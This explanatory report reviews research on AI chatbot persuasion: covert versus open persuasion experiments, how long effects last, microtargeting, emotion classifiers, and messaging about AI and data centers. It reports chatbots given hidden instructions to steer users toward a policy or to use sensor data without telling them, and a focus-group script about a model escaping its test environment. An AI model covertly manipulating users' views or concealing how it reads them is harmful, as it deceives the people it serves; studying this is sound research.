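The averages have wide margins of error, but the models ranked in the same order on both issues. The last two columns fit less well with the idea that facts do the persuading. The factual instruction, copied word for word from Hackenburg and colleagues, helped Claude and Grok a little but nearly halved GPT-5's effect. When Chen and colleagues had an AI model rate thousands of the conversations for ten tactics, citing sources and numbers had no relationship with how far people's opinions moved. Urging people to act, for example by signing a petition, had the strongest relationship, which may be because chatbots urge action once a person is already being persuaded. The factual instruction doesn't reliably make a model more persuasive, so a campaign would have to test it on whichever model it uses.

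### Eight weeks with a hidden advocate

In all of these experiments, researchers paid people to discuss a policy with a chatbot that was trying to persuade them. Velez and colleagues designed their field experiment to find out what happens when nobody sets the topic. In it, eight weeks of covert persuasion had about a tenth of the effect of one open conversation.

The team emailed 4.97 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and 4,423 joined a chatbot platform the team had built on models from DeepSeek and Anthropic. After four weeks in which people got used to the chatbot, the team randomly assigned 3,160 of them to three groups on August 4, 2026. For 1,422 people, the chatbot had a hidden instruction to look for talk of jobs, money, taxes or automation and add a sentence or two about universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone. It did this at most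 once per conversation and argued against whatever view the person held. Another 1,106 people had the ordinary chatbot, and 632 had the ordinary chatbot followed by an open debate in the final survey. Participants earned $4 for each week in which they had at least ten conversations.

The researchers chose basic income because they reasoned that a company tempted to steer its users would do so on a policy in which it has a stake, not on abortion. AI companies have a stake in basic income because it is one proposed answer to jobs lost to AI, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, chairs a nonprofit that has studied it. Basic income also suited a test of whether covert persuasion could work at all, because many Americans have no fixed view of it and it fits naturally into conversations about work and money.

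Even so, the chatbot raised basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations. After five weeks, only a third of the people with the covert version had encountered the subject, so the team added an economics story to everyone's news digest and suggested money topics on the home page, which raised the share to 60%. The final shift was 0.034 standard deviations, with a margin of error that just reached zero. In votes, the estimated effect was 1 point for the covert arguments (plausible range -1.6 to 3.7) and 21 points for the open debate (17 to 25).

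Low exposure explains only part of the gap. Among people whom the covert arguments did reach, the researchers estimated an effect of 0.068, still less than a fifth of the 0.36 from the open debate. People whose habits gave the chatbot more openings had over twice as many persuasive conversations as the rest, but their opinions shifted no more. The covert arguments may have been too brief. The covert chatbot wrote a median of 54 words about basic income per conversation, while the open debater wrote 212.

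A company could make its chatbot push harder, but users would be more likely to notice. Participants who used the covert version already rated the chatbot as slightly more biased, and were slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it. The authors also expect weaker effects on more polarized issues or in a prominent election. However, the experiment changed only the chatbot's instructions, and a company could also use post-training, which made models more persuasive in the *Science* study.

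A side test measured the effect of covert persuasion when users do discuss the subject. In July, before the main experiment, the researchers paid the same users to discuss social media with the chatbot. Half of them unknowingly got a version that argued that social media is good for mental health, and the others got a balanced one. Views of social media became more favorable by 0.17 standard deviations, five times the effect of the eight weeks on views of basic income. The side test is closer than the main experiment to the situation of a county resident who asks a chatbot whether data centers raise electric bills.

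Conversations about elections or voting are a small part of chatbot use. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures for the last week of September 2026, when such conversations made up about 0.5% of US conversations with Claude, only weeks before the midterms.

The experiment also gives a reason to discount the larger effects found in online studies. Before launch, the team tested open debates about basic income on 1,000 people from Prolific, the paid survey panel that Chen and colleagues also used. Opinion moved by 0.56 standard deviations with the DeepSeek model and 0.82 with Claude, compared with 0.36 among the voters in the main experiment. Professional survey-takers may be easier to persuade than the public, though the two tests also differed in other ways.

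### How long the change lasts

About a month after talking with GPT-4o, participants in Hackenburg and colleagues' study had kept 36% to 42% of the original shift. Participants in the *Nature* study had kept about a third. The shift in views of social media fell from 0.17 standard deviations to 0.10 after three weeks, and after nine weeks it was 0.03, too small to distinguish from zero. A change in one belief lasted longer, as people who had talked to the favorable version remained less likely for about eight weeks to think that scientists agree social media is harmful.

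Nobody knows how long the 21-point shift on basic income lasted. Velez and colleagues had planned a follow-up survey four weeks later but dropped it because the covert effect was so small.

A persuasive effect that fades within weeks can still matter if the decision it influences is hard to reverse. A campaign needs opinion to hold only until the vote, and a data center, once approved, may stand for decades. Supporters of a moratorium can also time their campaign to the vote, but if the moratorium expires after 18 months, they will have to persuade people again.

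### From one conversation to an electorate

The effect on a whole electorate is the share of voters who have the conversation multiplied by how far it moves them. If 2% of voters talk to a chatbot that shifts them by 21 points, opinion across the electorate moves by 0.02 × 21, or about 0.4 points. The table repeats this calculation for other levels of reach and shows what would remain after a month if 40% of the effect lasts.

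| Share of voters who have the conversation | Shift at once (points) | Shift a month later (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9%, the reply rate to the AI texts in Wisconsin | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 2% | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 8%, a low survey estimate of US adults who have used AI for election information | 1.7 | 0.7 |
| 40%, a high estimate of the same | 8.4 | 3.4 |

The two survey estimates come from the Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026). They cover people who looked for information, nearly all of them from chatbots that had not been instructed to take a side. The last two rows therefore describe what would happen if all those chatbots argued for the same policy.

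Even 0.4 is a high estimate, because nearly everyone in the open debate started on the other side, whereas a campaign may also reach people who already agree with it and can't be won over. If the county is evenly split and the chatbot talks to both halves, the gain drops to about 0.2. An opposing campaign with its own chatbot would cancel some of that gain.

Velez and colleagues say that effects this small could matter in a close election. If 0.4% of voters switch to the losing side, the gap narrows by 0.8 points, enough to overturn a result of 50.3 to 49.7. Such a shift could decide a close county referendum, but it would help an industry facing 60% or 70% opposition much less.

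Repeated contact might add to the effect, but in the one long experiment, weekly surveys of people who used the covert chatbot showed no detectable shift at any point in the treatment period and no clear rise over time. That chatbot only mentioned the issue in passing, though, and nobody has tested ten open debates with the same voter. The tenth would probably have less effect than the first, since anyone the earlier ones had persuaded can't change sides again.

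The number of voters a chatbot reaches limits the total shift in opinion more than its persuasiveness does. If a future chatbot moved people 30 points instead of 21 and reached 2% of voters, the total would rise from 0.4 points to 0.6. The present chatbot would do better by reaching 4%, for a total of about 0.8. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, also argues that turning persuasive ability into real-world influence may be harder than having it. Tadepalli goes further and says that there is no evidence of AI persuasion outside studies. That counts against shifts of 10 points, which somebody would probably have noticed, but not much against a shift of 0.4 points, which would be invisible in an ordinary election result.

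## Does microtargeting add to the effect?

Microtargeting could also increase a campaign's effect, but experiments have found anything from a 70% gain to none. Much of this variation arises because the studies compared targeting with different alternatives.

### The right comparison

The fair test compares the best message for each group with the best single message for everyone. Suppose half the voters in the invented county are renters and half are homeowners, and the campaign has two messages. Message A, about electric bills, moves renters 4 points and homeowners 1. Message B, about noise, moves renters 2 points and homeowners 3.

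| What the campaign sends | Renters | Homeowners | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to everyone | 4 | 1 | 2.5 |
| B to everyone | 2 | 3 | 2.5 |
| A to renters, B to homeowners | 4 | 3 | 3.5 |
| The same, with a quarter of each group misclassified | 3.5 | 2.5 | 3.0 |
| B to renters, A to homeowners | 2 | 1 | 1.5 |

Targeting adds 1 point to the 2.5 that either message would achieve alone. If the campaign's data put a quarter of people in the wrong group, the gain falls to half a point, and if the data sort people no better than chance, it disappears.

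The last row shows how a study can exaggerate the gain from targeting by comparing matched messages with mismatched ones. The difference is 2 points, but the real gain is 1 point, because without targeting everyone would get the same good message rather than a mismatched one.

For targeting to help, the groups must also respond best to different messages. If message A were better for both renters and homeowners, the campaign would send it to everyone. *When Is Heterogeneity Actionable for Personalization?* (2024) sets out a way to estimate whether a dataset is good enough for targeting. Its inputs include how much people's responses vary, how closely their responses to different messages correlate, and how large the prediction errors are.

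Luck is a bigger problem with targeting than with a single winner. If the county campaign splits each message's 500 readers into 250 renters and 250 homeowners and picks a winner for each group, the lead that winners gain by luck rises from about 2.1 points to about 3.0. Targeting would therefore appear to add 0.9 points even if all 20 messages were identical. As before, the remedy is a second test on new people.

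Targeting can also save money by choosing who gets a message. A campaign that can afford to reach only half the voters could send A to renters alone and move each of them 4 points, compared with 2.5 for a random half. In *Benefits of Microtargeting To Free Speech And Democracy* (Institute for Free Speech, 2021), Baiocco argues that targeting makes advocacy cheaper and lets campaigns talk to voters about the issues they care about. Experiments that show everyone a message don't measure this saving.

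### Ads matched to personality

In 2017 the psychologist Sandra Matz and colleagues published a Facebook experiment involving more than 3.5 million people. *Utilizing Social Media Data for Psychoanalysis to Study Human Personality* describes how they predicted users' personalities, focusing on extraversion and openness to experience, and showed them ads designed to suit those traits. People were more likely to click on ads that matched their personality, according to *On the Use of Proxies in Political Ad Targeting* (2024).

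Language models have since removed the cost of writing a version for each personality. In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (2024), Matz and colleagues had ChatGPT write the ads. In one study, more extraverted people rated an iPhone ad aimed at extraverts as more effective. The price people said they would pay also rose by $33 for each standard deviation of extraversion. The increase for openness was $19, which could have been due to chance.

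*The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* (2024) applied the idea to political ads and found small but consistent effects across four studies. Its simulation suggests that replacing a typical mismatch with a perfect match would persuade about 2,500 more people in every 100,000. But it counts people as persuaded if they rated the ad above the midpoint of a persuasiveness scale, which doesn't show that they changed their minds about a policy. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) draws a similar distinction, noting experiments in which a chatbot's style changed people's trust and empathy without consistently changing what they donated.

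The iPhone and political-ad studies also compare people an ad suits with people it suits less well. That comparison is closer to the 2-point gap between matched and mismatched messages in the county example than to the 1-point gain. The studies are good evidence that fit matters, but they don't show that targeting would work better than a campaign's best general ad.

### Ads chosen from test results

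Matz and colleagues started from a theory about which personalities would like which ads. Harukawa (2021) instead trained a model on how people actually responded to political ads and used it to match people with ads. Ben Tappin, Chloe Wittenberg and colleagues tested a version of this approach against the best single ad in experiments from 2022.

MIT News' *Study: Microtargeting works, just not the way people think* describes the two phases. In the first, more than 23,000 people either watched one of many video ads about a policy or, in the control group, got basic information about it. The policies were universal basic income and the US Citizenship Act of 2021, President Biden's immigration bill. The researchers trained a model on the results to predict which ad would work best for whom. In the second phase, they showed more than 5,000 new people either the ad the model selected for them,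 the best ad overall, a random ad or just the basic information. Using new people kept ads that had done well by chance in the first phase from inflating the result.

The targeted ads were about 70% more persuasive than the best single ad. If the single ad moved people 2 points, targeting would add another 1.4. Targeting by one characteristic, such as party, worked as well as targeting by up to four. A campaign would therefore need little personal data to get this gain, but it would need a large test.

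The gain from targeting depended heavily on the issue. On immigration, targeting was more than twice as persuasive as the best single ad, according to a summary by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin. Since the overall gain was 70%, the gain on basic income must have been much smaller. A likely reason is that Democrats and Republicans already had different concerns about immigration, whereas many Americans had no fixed view of basic income.

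The team also tried choosing which issue to raise with each person, but this did no better than showing everyone a single well-tested ad. A data-center campaign has only one issue, so the first experiment is more relevant, though it doesn't show whether data centers are more like immigration or basic income.

David Rand, a co-author, told MIT News that political campaigns lack the feedback that makes commercial targeting work. A shop finds out whether an ad sold anything, while a campaign rarely learns how a particular person's opinion or vote changed.

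### Profiles given to a language model

With a language model, a campaign can skip the large test and ask the model for a message suited to a person's profile. *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024) tested this with GPT-4 on more than 8,000 people. Some read a message tailored to facts such as their age, religion and party, some read one tailored to the wrong profile, and some read a general message. The figures are percentage-point shifts compared with a control group.

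| Issue | Tailored to the reader | General message | Tailored to a wrong profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital privacy | 8.0 | 6.4 | 8.0 |
| Sanctions on China | 7.3 | 11.9 | 4.2 |
| Support for NATO | 5.6 | 8.4 | 1.0 |
| Renewable energy | 0.4 | 1.1 | 0.1 |
| Weighted average | 4.8 | 6.2 | 3.1 |

On average, the general message did slightly better than the tailored one, though the difference could be due to chance. The general message did clearly better on China and NATO. Messages GPT-4 wrote from one fact worked about as well as those it wrote from nine.

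Hackenburg and Margetts suggest that the best arguments on these issues may appeal to most people. GPT-4 may also have been inaccurate about what particular groups believe, or written stereotyped messages for varied groups such as Democrats. Readers of the tailored messages were 3 points more likely to think that AI had written them.

GPT-4 is now an old model, but later studies mostly had similar results. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (2025) found that AI messages shifted attitudes by 2.5 to 4 points, and found no evidence that tailored messages worked better than a single general one.

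The 2025 *Science* study by Hackenburg and colleagues used stronger models and tried three ways of personalizing a conversation. One gave the chatbot the person's starting opinion and their written reasons for it. Another trained models on conversations paired with each person's opinions and nine facts about them. The third used personal data in the reward model that chose among possible replies. Personalization added 0.43 points on average, with a range of 0.22 to 0.64, and no method added more than 1 point. If 2% of voters had such a conversation, personalization would add less than 0.01 points across the electorate.

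### GPT-4 as a debating opponent

The most widely cited evidence for AI microtargeting is *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025). In the study, 900 people spent about ten minutes debating questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms, against either GPT-4 or another participant. Half of the opponents could see the person's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and politics.

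When GPT-4 had a profile of the person it was debating, that person had 81.2% higher odds of ending up closer to their opponent's view than someone who debated a human without a profile. This means that when one of the two was more persuasive, it was GPT-4 about 64% of the time, not that 81% more people changed their minds. Humans were not measurably more persuasive when they had a profile.

The 81.2% figure combines the effect of the profile with the effect of replacing a human with GPT-4. Isolating the profile's effect requires comparing GPT-4 with and without it. The original paper reported that GPT-4 did significantly better with a profile, but this rested on a calculation error, which the journal corrected in September 2026 in an *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026). The corrected estimate is that the profile raised the odds by 48.7%, with a range from a 2.9%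 fall to a 127.6% rise, so the study is compatible with a large gain from targeting or with none.

Dalmiere and colleagues still used the larger number as the effect of personalization when they planned the sample size of their 2026 experiment. They converted it to 0.33 standard deviations, while the same formula gives about 0.22 for the corrected figure. In their results, personalized GPT-4 texts moved opinion no more than a neutral text did. The experiment had no group that read unpersonalized GPT-4 texts, so it doesn't show whether personalization made the texts more persuasive.

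### Values, donations and memory

Matching a message to someone's moral values could work better than matching it to their age or party. Crabtree, Holbein and colleagues (*Can AI Help Reduce Prejudice?*, *PNAS Nexus*, 2026) randomly assigned 2,877 Americans to discuss transgender rights with GPT-4o or to have no conversation. GPT-4o framed its arguments around the values each person had ranked highly in a questionnaire, such as care, fairness or loyalty. Support rose by 0.09 to 0.29 standard deviations across several measures, but much of the gain had disappeared a week later.

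The experiment had no group that talked to a chatbot without this matching, as the authors acknowledge, so it can't separate the effect of matching from that of the rest of the conversation. Opinions moved further in conversations that fitted the person's values more closely, but some people may respond more openly for other reasons, which could produce both the closer fit and the bigger change. In the *Science* study, which did have such a comparison, appeals to people's values did poorly.

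Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026), in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, compared general, tailored and wrongly tailored charity appeals in two experiments with about 650 people each. Participants could divide a 10-cent bonus between themselves and the charities. Tailoring made the appeals more effective in one experiment, and wrong tailoring made them less effective in the other. This matters for a campaign with poor data, because a misclassified voter may be less persuaded than one who got the general appeal.

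A chatbot company has better data than most campaigns, because its product can remember earlier conversations. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch et al., 2026), a Google DeepMind study, 992 people asked a chatbot for relationship advice on five consecutive days. One version remembered past sessions, another had a summary of a long questionnaire, and a third had no personal information. How close people felt to the chatbot, and how useful they found it, depended more on repeated use than on personalization. But personalization affected how people shared information and responded to advice, and these effects varied with the source of the data. The chatbot wasn't trying to persuade anyone of a policy, so the study doesn't show how well a company could use a chatbot's memory to do that.

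### Why the results differ

The type of data probably explains part of the disagreement. Tappin and colleagues had thousands of responses showing which ads worked for which people, while GPT-4 had to infer this from a profile. A campaign with only a voter list would also have to infer which ads work for whom.

Targeting adds less when the general message is strong. If the county example also had a message C that moved both renters and homeowners 3.5 points, sending it to everyone would do as well as the earlier targeting with A and B. The best targeting would then send A to renters and C to homeowners for an average of 3.75, so the gain from targeting would fall from 1 point to 0.25. Language models make strong general messages easier to produce, and message testing helps to find them. Better models may make better use of a profile, but they may also write better messages for everyone, so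 it isn't clear that the gain will grow.

A chatbot can adapt during a conversation without any profile. If a homeowner says that noise is the problem, the chatbot can talk about noise. This may be why personal data added so little in the *Science* study. Salvi and colleagues told GPT-4 to write only one or two sentences at each stage of the debate, which gave it less chance to learn what would persuade its opponent and may have made the profile more useful.

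Many of the tests were also too small to settle the question. Salvi and colleagues had only 150 debates for each combination of opponent and profile. With the county's standard deviation of 25 points, a test would need about 26,000 people in each group for a margin of error as small as the 0.43-point gain in the *Science* study. Asking people's opinions beforehand reduces that number, but a county campaign is still unlikely to find out whether its targeting adds anything.

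A campaign that has tested its messages well should expect a small gain from giving an AI people's profiles. The gain might be larger on an issue that divides the public along an obvious line, if the campaign has the resources to learn from test results. Averages can also hide differences between groups. In Hackenburg and Margetts' experiment, tailored messages moved people aged 46 or older more than younger people. *Targeted digital voter suppression efforts likely decrease voter turnout* (2026) cites a large field experiment in which social media campaigns had no effect on average but mobilized some subgroups.

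### Telling different people different things

Targeting can be objectionable even if it adds almost nothing to a message's persuasive effect, because it lets a speaker tell two groups different things without either knowing. A moratorium campaign could tell local businesses that it wants a short pause and tell environmentalists that the pause is a first step toward a ban. A developer could promise construction workers years of building while telling the site's neighbors that the work will be over quickly. Either campaign could do this with messages of average persuasiveness, as long as neither audience learns what the other was told.

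Something like this happened in the 2024 presidential election, when ads gave different groups of voters opposite pictures of Kamala Harris's position on Israel. Davis's *A Case for Regulating Political Microtargeting* opens with this example, under the heading "Kamala Harris: the Pro-Israel and Pro-Palestine Candidate?" Journalists and opponents can point out such contradictions on billboards, but not in ads they never see.

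The people who see a targeted ad may be the least likely to challenge it. *On the Use of Proxies in Political Ad Targeting* describes research on ads by Russia's Internet Research Agency, which targeted Americans by ethnicity. Voters from the ethnic group an ad targeted were less likely than others to spot misinformation in it or to report it.

A campaign that uses a language model to tailor its messages may not know what it has told people. If it sends a separate text to each of 50,000 residents, nobody on its staff will read them all, and the model may have changed the substance as well as the tone. *Who Gets Which Message?* (2026) audits how models change their language and rhetoric for different demographic groups, and warns that the results may contain stereotypes. To limit misuse, the researchers released their evaluation code but no targeting system.

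Telling people that an ad is targeted solves only part of this problem. In *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025) tested pop-up warnings on personality-matched political ads in three studies, and the ads kept an advantage. Even a warning that worked perfectly would not let a homeowner see what the campaign sent to the renter next door.

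## Can emotion classifiers read and use the public's feelings?

Feelings can change within an afternoon, so profiles based on stable traits such as age, party and personality miss them. A campaign that knew what each person felt could, in theory, tailor its messages to those feelings. Emotion classifiers can roughly summarize the feelings expressed in thousands of comments, but they are unreliable about individuals. The most direct evidence that acting on their guesses changes minds comes from an experiment with 24 people.

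### How software labels a comment

To build the county campaign's text classifier, developers start with thousands of short texts and pay annotators to label each one with emotions from a fixed list. The list might have six emotions or many more; GoEmotions, a widely used set of Reddit comments, has 27. The developers then train a model on these examples, adjusting it until its predictions match the labels as closely as possible.

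For each new comment, the model produces a probability for every label. Suppose a resident writes, "They signed the deal before anyone here had heard of it. What happens to my electric bill?" The model might give anger 0.7, fear 0.55 and sadness 0.1. The campaign has to choose a cutoff. At 0.5 the comment counts as both angry and fearful, and at 0.6 it counts only as angry. A lower cutoff finds more fearful people but also flags more people who aren't afraid. With a large language model, the campaign can skip training and give the model a list of emotions, but it still needs human labels to check the answers.

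The 0.55 is roughly the model's estimate of how likely an annotator would be to choose "fear" for the comment, not a measure of how afraid the resident is. Annotators often disagree. *The Structure of Disagreement in Emotion Annotation* (2026) examined labels for 1,677 passages of Hemingway's *The Old Man and the Sea* and for two other datasets. Emotions overlapped, some annotators used labels more freely than others, and annotators drew the lines between categories in different places. A majority vote discards most of this information. If three annotators see anger in a comment and two see fear, the model is trained only on the label "anger".

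*Fear Is Not Always Fear* (2026) found that the label "fear" can also mean different things in different datasets. Two classifiers trained on different datasets could therefore find different amounts of fear in the same comments, and each be correct by the labels in its own training data.

Accuracy figures depend on how strict the test is. *Exposing Weaknesses in Emotion Recognition in Conversations* (2026) tested eight language models on dialogue, including lines from the sitcom *Friends*. The models scored 79% to 93% on those lines, but an answer counted as correct if it matched at least one annotator's label. Agreement between the models was 69% on that dataset and 59% on another. The models agreed more on positive emotions, but a data-center campaign would mostly be looking for fear and anger. *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (2026) cites research showing that language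 models lean toward negative emotions, which would make a county look angrier than it is.

Even a perfect classifier would describe only the words, which may not match what the writer feels. People who write to a county board have a reason to sound more worried than they are, and some may have copied their wording from an advocacy group.

### Faces, voices and body signals

Other classifiers use recordings or sensors, for which EU law has special rules. Face software finds the face in each frame of a video, measures movements such as a lowered brow, and converts them into a probability for each emotion. Voice software does the same with pitch, loudness and speed. Watches and headsets can measure heart rate or pupil size.

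Researchers have long disputed whether these signals reveal feelings. The psychologist Paul Ekman argued from research in several cultures that people everywhere recognize the expressions of a few basic emotions, which *From seeing to showing* lists as happiness, sadness, anger, fear, disgust and surprise. If each emotion had its own facial expression, software could identify emotions from camera images.

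*Emotional expressions reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019) reviewed more than 1,000 findings and concluded that a face is a poor guide to a feeling without the context. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Weaknesses in Emotion-Expression Research Outlined in New Report*, Barrett explains that people scowl only about 25% of the time when they are angry, and that they also scowl when they aren't angry. Software that looked for scowls would therefore miss about three-quarters of angry moments and raise false alarms.

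Later research supports parts of both positions. In *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states*, actors posed for photographs in response to detailed scenarios. Of 13 emotion categories, only fear, happiness and surprise had even moderately reliable expressions. But *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* analyzed 45,231 reaction videos from North America, Europe and Japan and identified 12 dimensions of facial expression that distinguished what people felt. Both results could be true, because a link that appears across thousands of videos may be too weak to identify what one person is feeling. *What is missing in the study of emotion expression?* (Straulino, Scarpazza and Sartori, 2023) describes the debate as unresolved and points out that people also express emotion with the rest of their bodies.

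People also misread emotions. According to *Representations of facial expressions since Darwin*, adults correctly label about 80% of a standard set of emotion photographs. Researchers selected clear expressions for that set, so a bored resident on a webcam would probably be harder to read.

### Most of the people it flags may not be afraid

Suppose a campaign uses software to classify 100,000 people, of whom 10,000 are fearful, and the software correctly classifies 80% of the fearful people and 80% of everyone else. It correctly flags 8,000 people as fearful and wrongly flags 18,000 of the other 90,000. Only 31% of the 26,000 people it flags are afraid.

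The result depends on how common fear is as well as on how accurate the software is.

| Fearful people among the 100,000 | Accuracy on both groups | People flagged | Share of them who are fearful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 80% | 20,600 | 4% |
| 10,000 | 80% | 26,000 | 31% |
| 10,000 | 95% | 14,000 | 68% |
| 50,000 | 80% | 50,000 | 80% |

Targeting a group that is 31% fearful can work worse than sending it a general message, even though fearful people are three times as common in that group as in the population. Suppose a message about fear moves fearful people 4 points and everyone else 1, while a general message moves everyone 2. Sending the fear message to the flagged group would move opinion there by 1.9 points on average, slightly less than the general message would. In this example, more than a third of the flagged people would have to be afraid for the targeting to be worthwhile.

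Estimating how many people are afraid is much easier than identifying them. The software flags 26% of people when only 10% are afraid, but a campaign that knows the software's error rates can correct the total. The software would flag 20% of people if nobody were afraid and 80% if everybody were. Since 26% is a tenth of the way from 20% to 80%, about 10% of people are afraid. The correction can't show which of the 26,000 flagged people are afraid.

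The corrected estimate will be wrong if the error rates used to calculate it are wrong. If the software wrongly flags 25% of calm people on this topic instead of 20%, the corrected estimate rises from 10% to 17.5% even though nobody's feelings have changed. The campaign can check the error rates by having people label a few hundred of the comments it is analyzing.

The county could also ask people directly. The Annenberg Public Policy Center asked US adults whether AI would do good or harm in 13 areas. They were most negative about privacy, where 69% expected harm and 6% expected good, followed by children's safety online and jobs. A survey also reaches people who would never write to the county. Neither a survey nor a summary of comments requires the record of named people's feelings that a campaign would need to choose messages by emotion.

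### Acting on feelings

In January 2012, Facebook spent a week changing the emotional content of some users' news feeds. The experiment covered 689,003 people, and Kramer, Guillory and Hancock published it in 2014 as *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks*. Software counted a post as positive or negative if it contained at least one word from a list of positive or negative words. Facebook left out some of the positive posts from some people's feeds and some of the negative posts from others'.

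People who saw fewer positive posts used about one fewer positive word per thousand, and slightly more negative ones. The largest effects were about 0.02 standard deviations. Users may have been matching the tone around them without feeling any different. Facebook had relied on its general terms for consent, and after a public outcry the journal published an expression of concern. The software classified posts, not readers, and Facebook chose at random who saw what, so the experiment didn't test whether choosing content to suit someone's feelings works.

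*Sensed but Not Told* reports a much smaller experiment that came closer. Xiaoyan Wei's team at Adelaide University gave 24 people a virtual reality headset that measured heart rate and pupil size. Each person had four conversations of six to eight minutes with OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, which argued against an opinion they held on a topic such as education or the cost of living. In two of the four, the chatbot received this data at every turn, with instructions to infer the person's state, choose a suitable tone and not mention the signals. In the other two it had neither the data nor the instructions. Participants did not learn until after the second conversation that the chatbot could read their signals.

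Before people knew about the sensing, they rated the chatbot's persuasiveness at 3.75 out of 7 when it had the signals and 2.33 when it didn't, a gap of 1.42 points. Afterward the gap was 0.33, which could be due to chance. Across all four conversations, opinion moved toward the chatbot's side in 53% of conversations with sensing (25 of 47) and 26% without (12 of 46). On a seven-point scale, opinion moved an average of 0.57 points further with sensing (range 0.06 to 1.07).

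The smaller gap suggests that telling people about the sensing made the chatbot seem less persuasive, but the conversations in which people knew always came last, so tiredness or familiarity could also explain the difference. The team found no sign that opinions changed less when people knew. One participant who knew about the sensing "couldn't really tell what it was doing with it."

The sample was small and came from a university, and each conversation was about a different topic. The bigger problem is that nothing shows the chatbot read anyone's emotions correctly. A racing heart can come from fear, excitement or irritation, and the researchers treated the signals as ambiguous. The chatbot also asked questions in about 68% of its replies when it had the signals, compared with 92% when it didn't, so its more assertive style may have been what persuaded people.

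Giving the chatbot somebody else's heart rate, with the same instructions, would help separate these explanations. If the chatbot were just as persuasive, reading the person's own feelings would have added nothing. In a pilot, judges saw the chatbot adapt to emotion in nearly every reply when it had both signals and instructions, but in only 15% when it had the instructions alone. The signals changed what it wrote, though false signals might have done the same.

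### Emotional appeals and factual ones

Even an accurate reading of someone's fear would help only if a message aimed at that fear persuaded them more than a good general one. In the 2025 *Science* study, Hackenburg and colleagues compared eight instructions for chatbots, and the instruction to use facts and evidence worked best. The other seven were to be persuasive, tell stories, describe what other people think, appeal to the person's moral values, argue as politicians do in parliament, draw out the person's views before arguing (deep canvassing), or choose freely among all the strategies.

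The next-best strategy added 1.4 points to the effect of the plain instruction, a little over half of what facts added. Deep canvassing did worse than the plain instruction, although it is the strategy closest to finding out how someone feels and responding to it. None of the eight told the model to provoke fear or anger, however, and storytelling was the nearest to an emotional appeal. A fact can also be frightening. A chatbot that accurately describes a proposed increase in electric bills is giving evidence and causing worry at once, so the study doesn't show that emotion is useless. (Whether such an appeal is manipulative is a separate question.)

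The contests that Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues held between AI and champion debaters also suggest that AI persuades mainly by supplying a lot of material. The AI wrote 294 words per reply to the debaters' 54, and it lost its lead when it had to match their length and speed. If it had been winning by sensing people's moods, it should have kept some of that lead. The number of facts can't be the whole explanation, though. Practicing against the AI led debaters to make 54% more checkable claims, but their persuasiveness rose by only 1 point, which could be chance.

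### Messages about AI

Researchers have tested messages about AI in two ways. Some compared readers of a message with a control group. Others asked people to pick the best of several messages, which shows which one they prefer but not how much it would persuade them.

Arguments about jobs have tested well both for building data centers and for regulating AI. In July, the Rainey Center's *Jobs Wins the Argument* (2026) showed 1,017 registered voters two arguments for data centers at a time, from a set of nine, and had them choose between the two. The promise of blue-collar jobs won 65% of its pairings, more than any other. On the regulation side, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues had 1,063 Americans pick the most and least compelling of 18 warnings about AI in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025). Warnings about jobs and children did best.

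In *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of such messages on 11,418 people in the US, Germany and Italy in late 2024, with a control group for comparison. Some read a fictional politician's statement that AI and automation would destroy jobs, and others read an optimistic or a balanced statement. The pessimistic statement raised the share who wanted politicians to intervene by 6.7 percentage points, from 64%, and the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6 points. A follow-up of 2,991 participants about two months later found no difference between the groups. The pessimistic statement did not make people more willing to sign a petition, and the other two made them less willing.

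The county campaign's classifier found fear about electric bills, so they are the obvious subject for its messages. In Climate Power's *NEW POLLING*, people shown pairs of worries about data centers chose utility costs 64% of the time. But people may be thinking about more than their bills. The Salata Institute's *On data centers, local vibes matter more than electricity prices* (2026) describes a survey of 1,000 Americans in which expected quality of life was nearly three times as strongly linked to support for data centers as any other factor, including electricity prices. This is a correlation, so it doesn't prove that a message about quality of life would work better.

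*Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025) tested messages about AI's energy use on 2,142 Americans. A negative message made people's view of AI's environmental impact 29 points worse on a scale from -100 to 100, but raised support for regulating AI companies by only 5.4 points on a scale of the same length. The message was about emissions and total energy use, so the results are only a rough guide to the effects of messages about household bills. Attributing the message to a scientist or a journalist made little difference.

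Catastrophe ranked lowest in the ranking by Trippenbach and colleagues, but it can still affect people who read about it at length. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, had 97 people read articles about catastrophic risks. Afterward, the readers had a more negative view of AI's effect on society and less confidence in safety testing, though the study compared their answers only with the ones they gave before reading. The evidence on whether they became more worried about humans losing control of AI was inconclusive. These warnings also don't seem to distract people from current problems. In three experiments by Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi with over 10,000 people in the US and UK, summarized by the Swiss research initiative DIZH, concern about present harms stayed high after dramatic warnings.

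A real incident may make catastrophe more believable. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups that rated messages supporting regulation. The first script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, which liberals found fairly convincing but conservatives did not. The second described an OpenAI model that had escaped its test environment and hacked others. Many participants were horrified, and Engagious reports a "sizable persuasive effect." There was no control group, and the firm had also changed other parts of the script, so the incident may not account for the whole effect. The story was also both factual and frightening, so it is hard to tell which kind of appeal worked.

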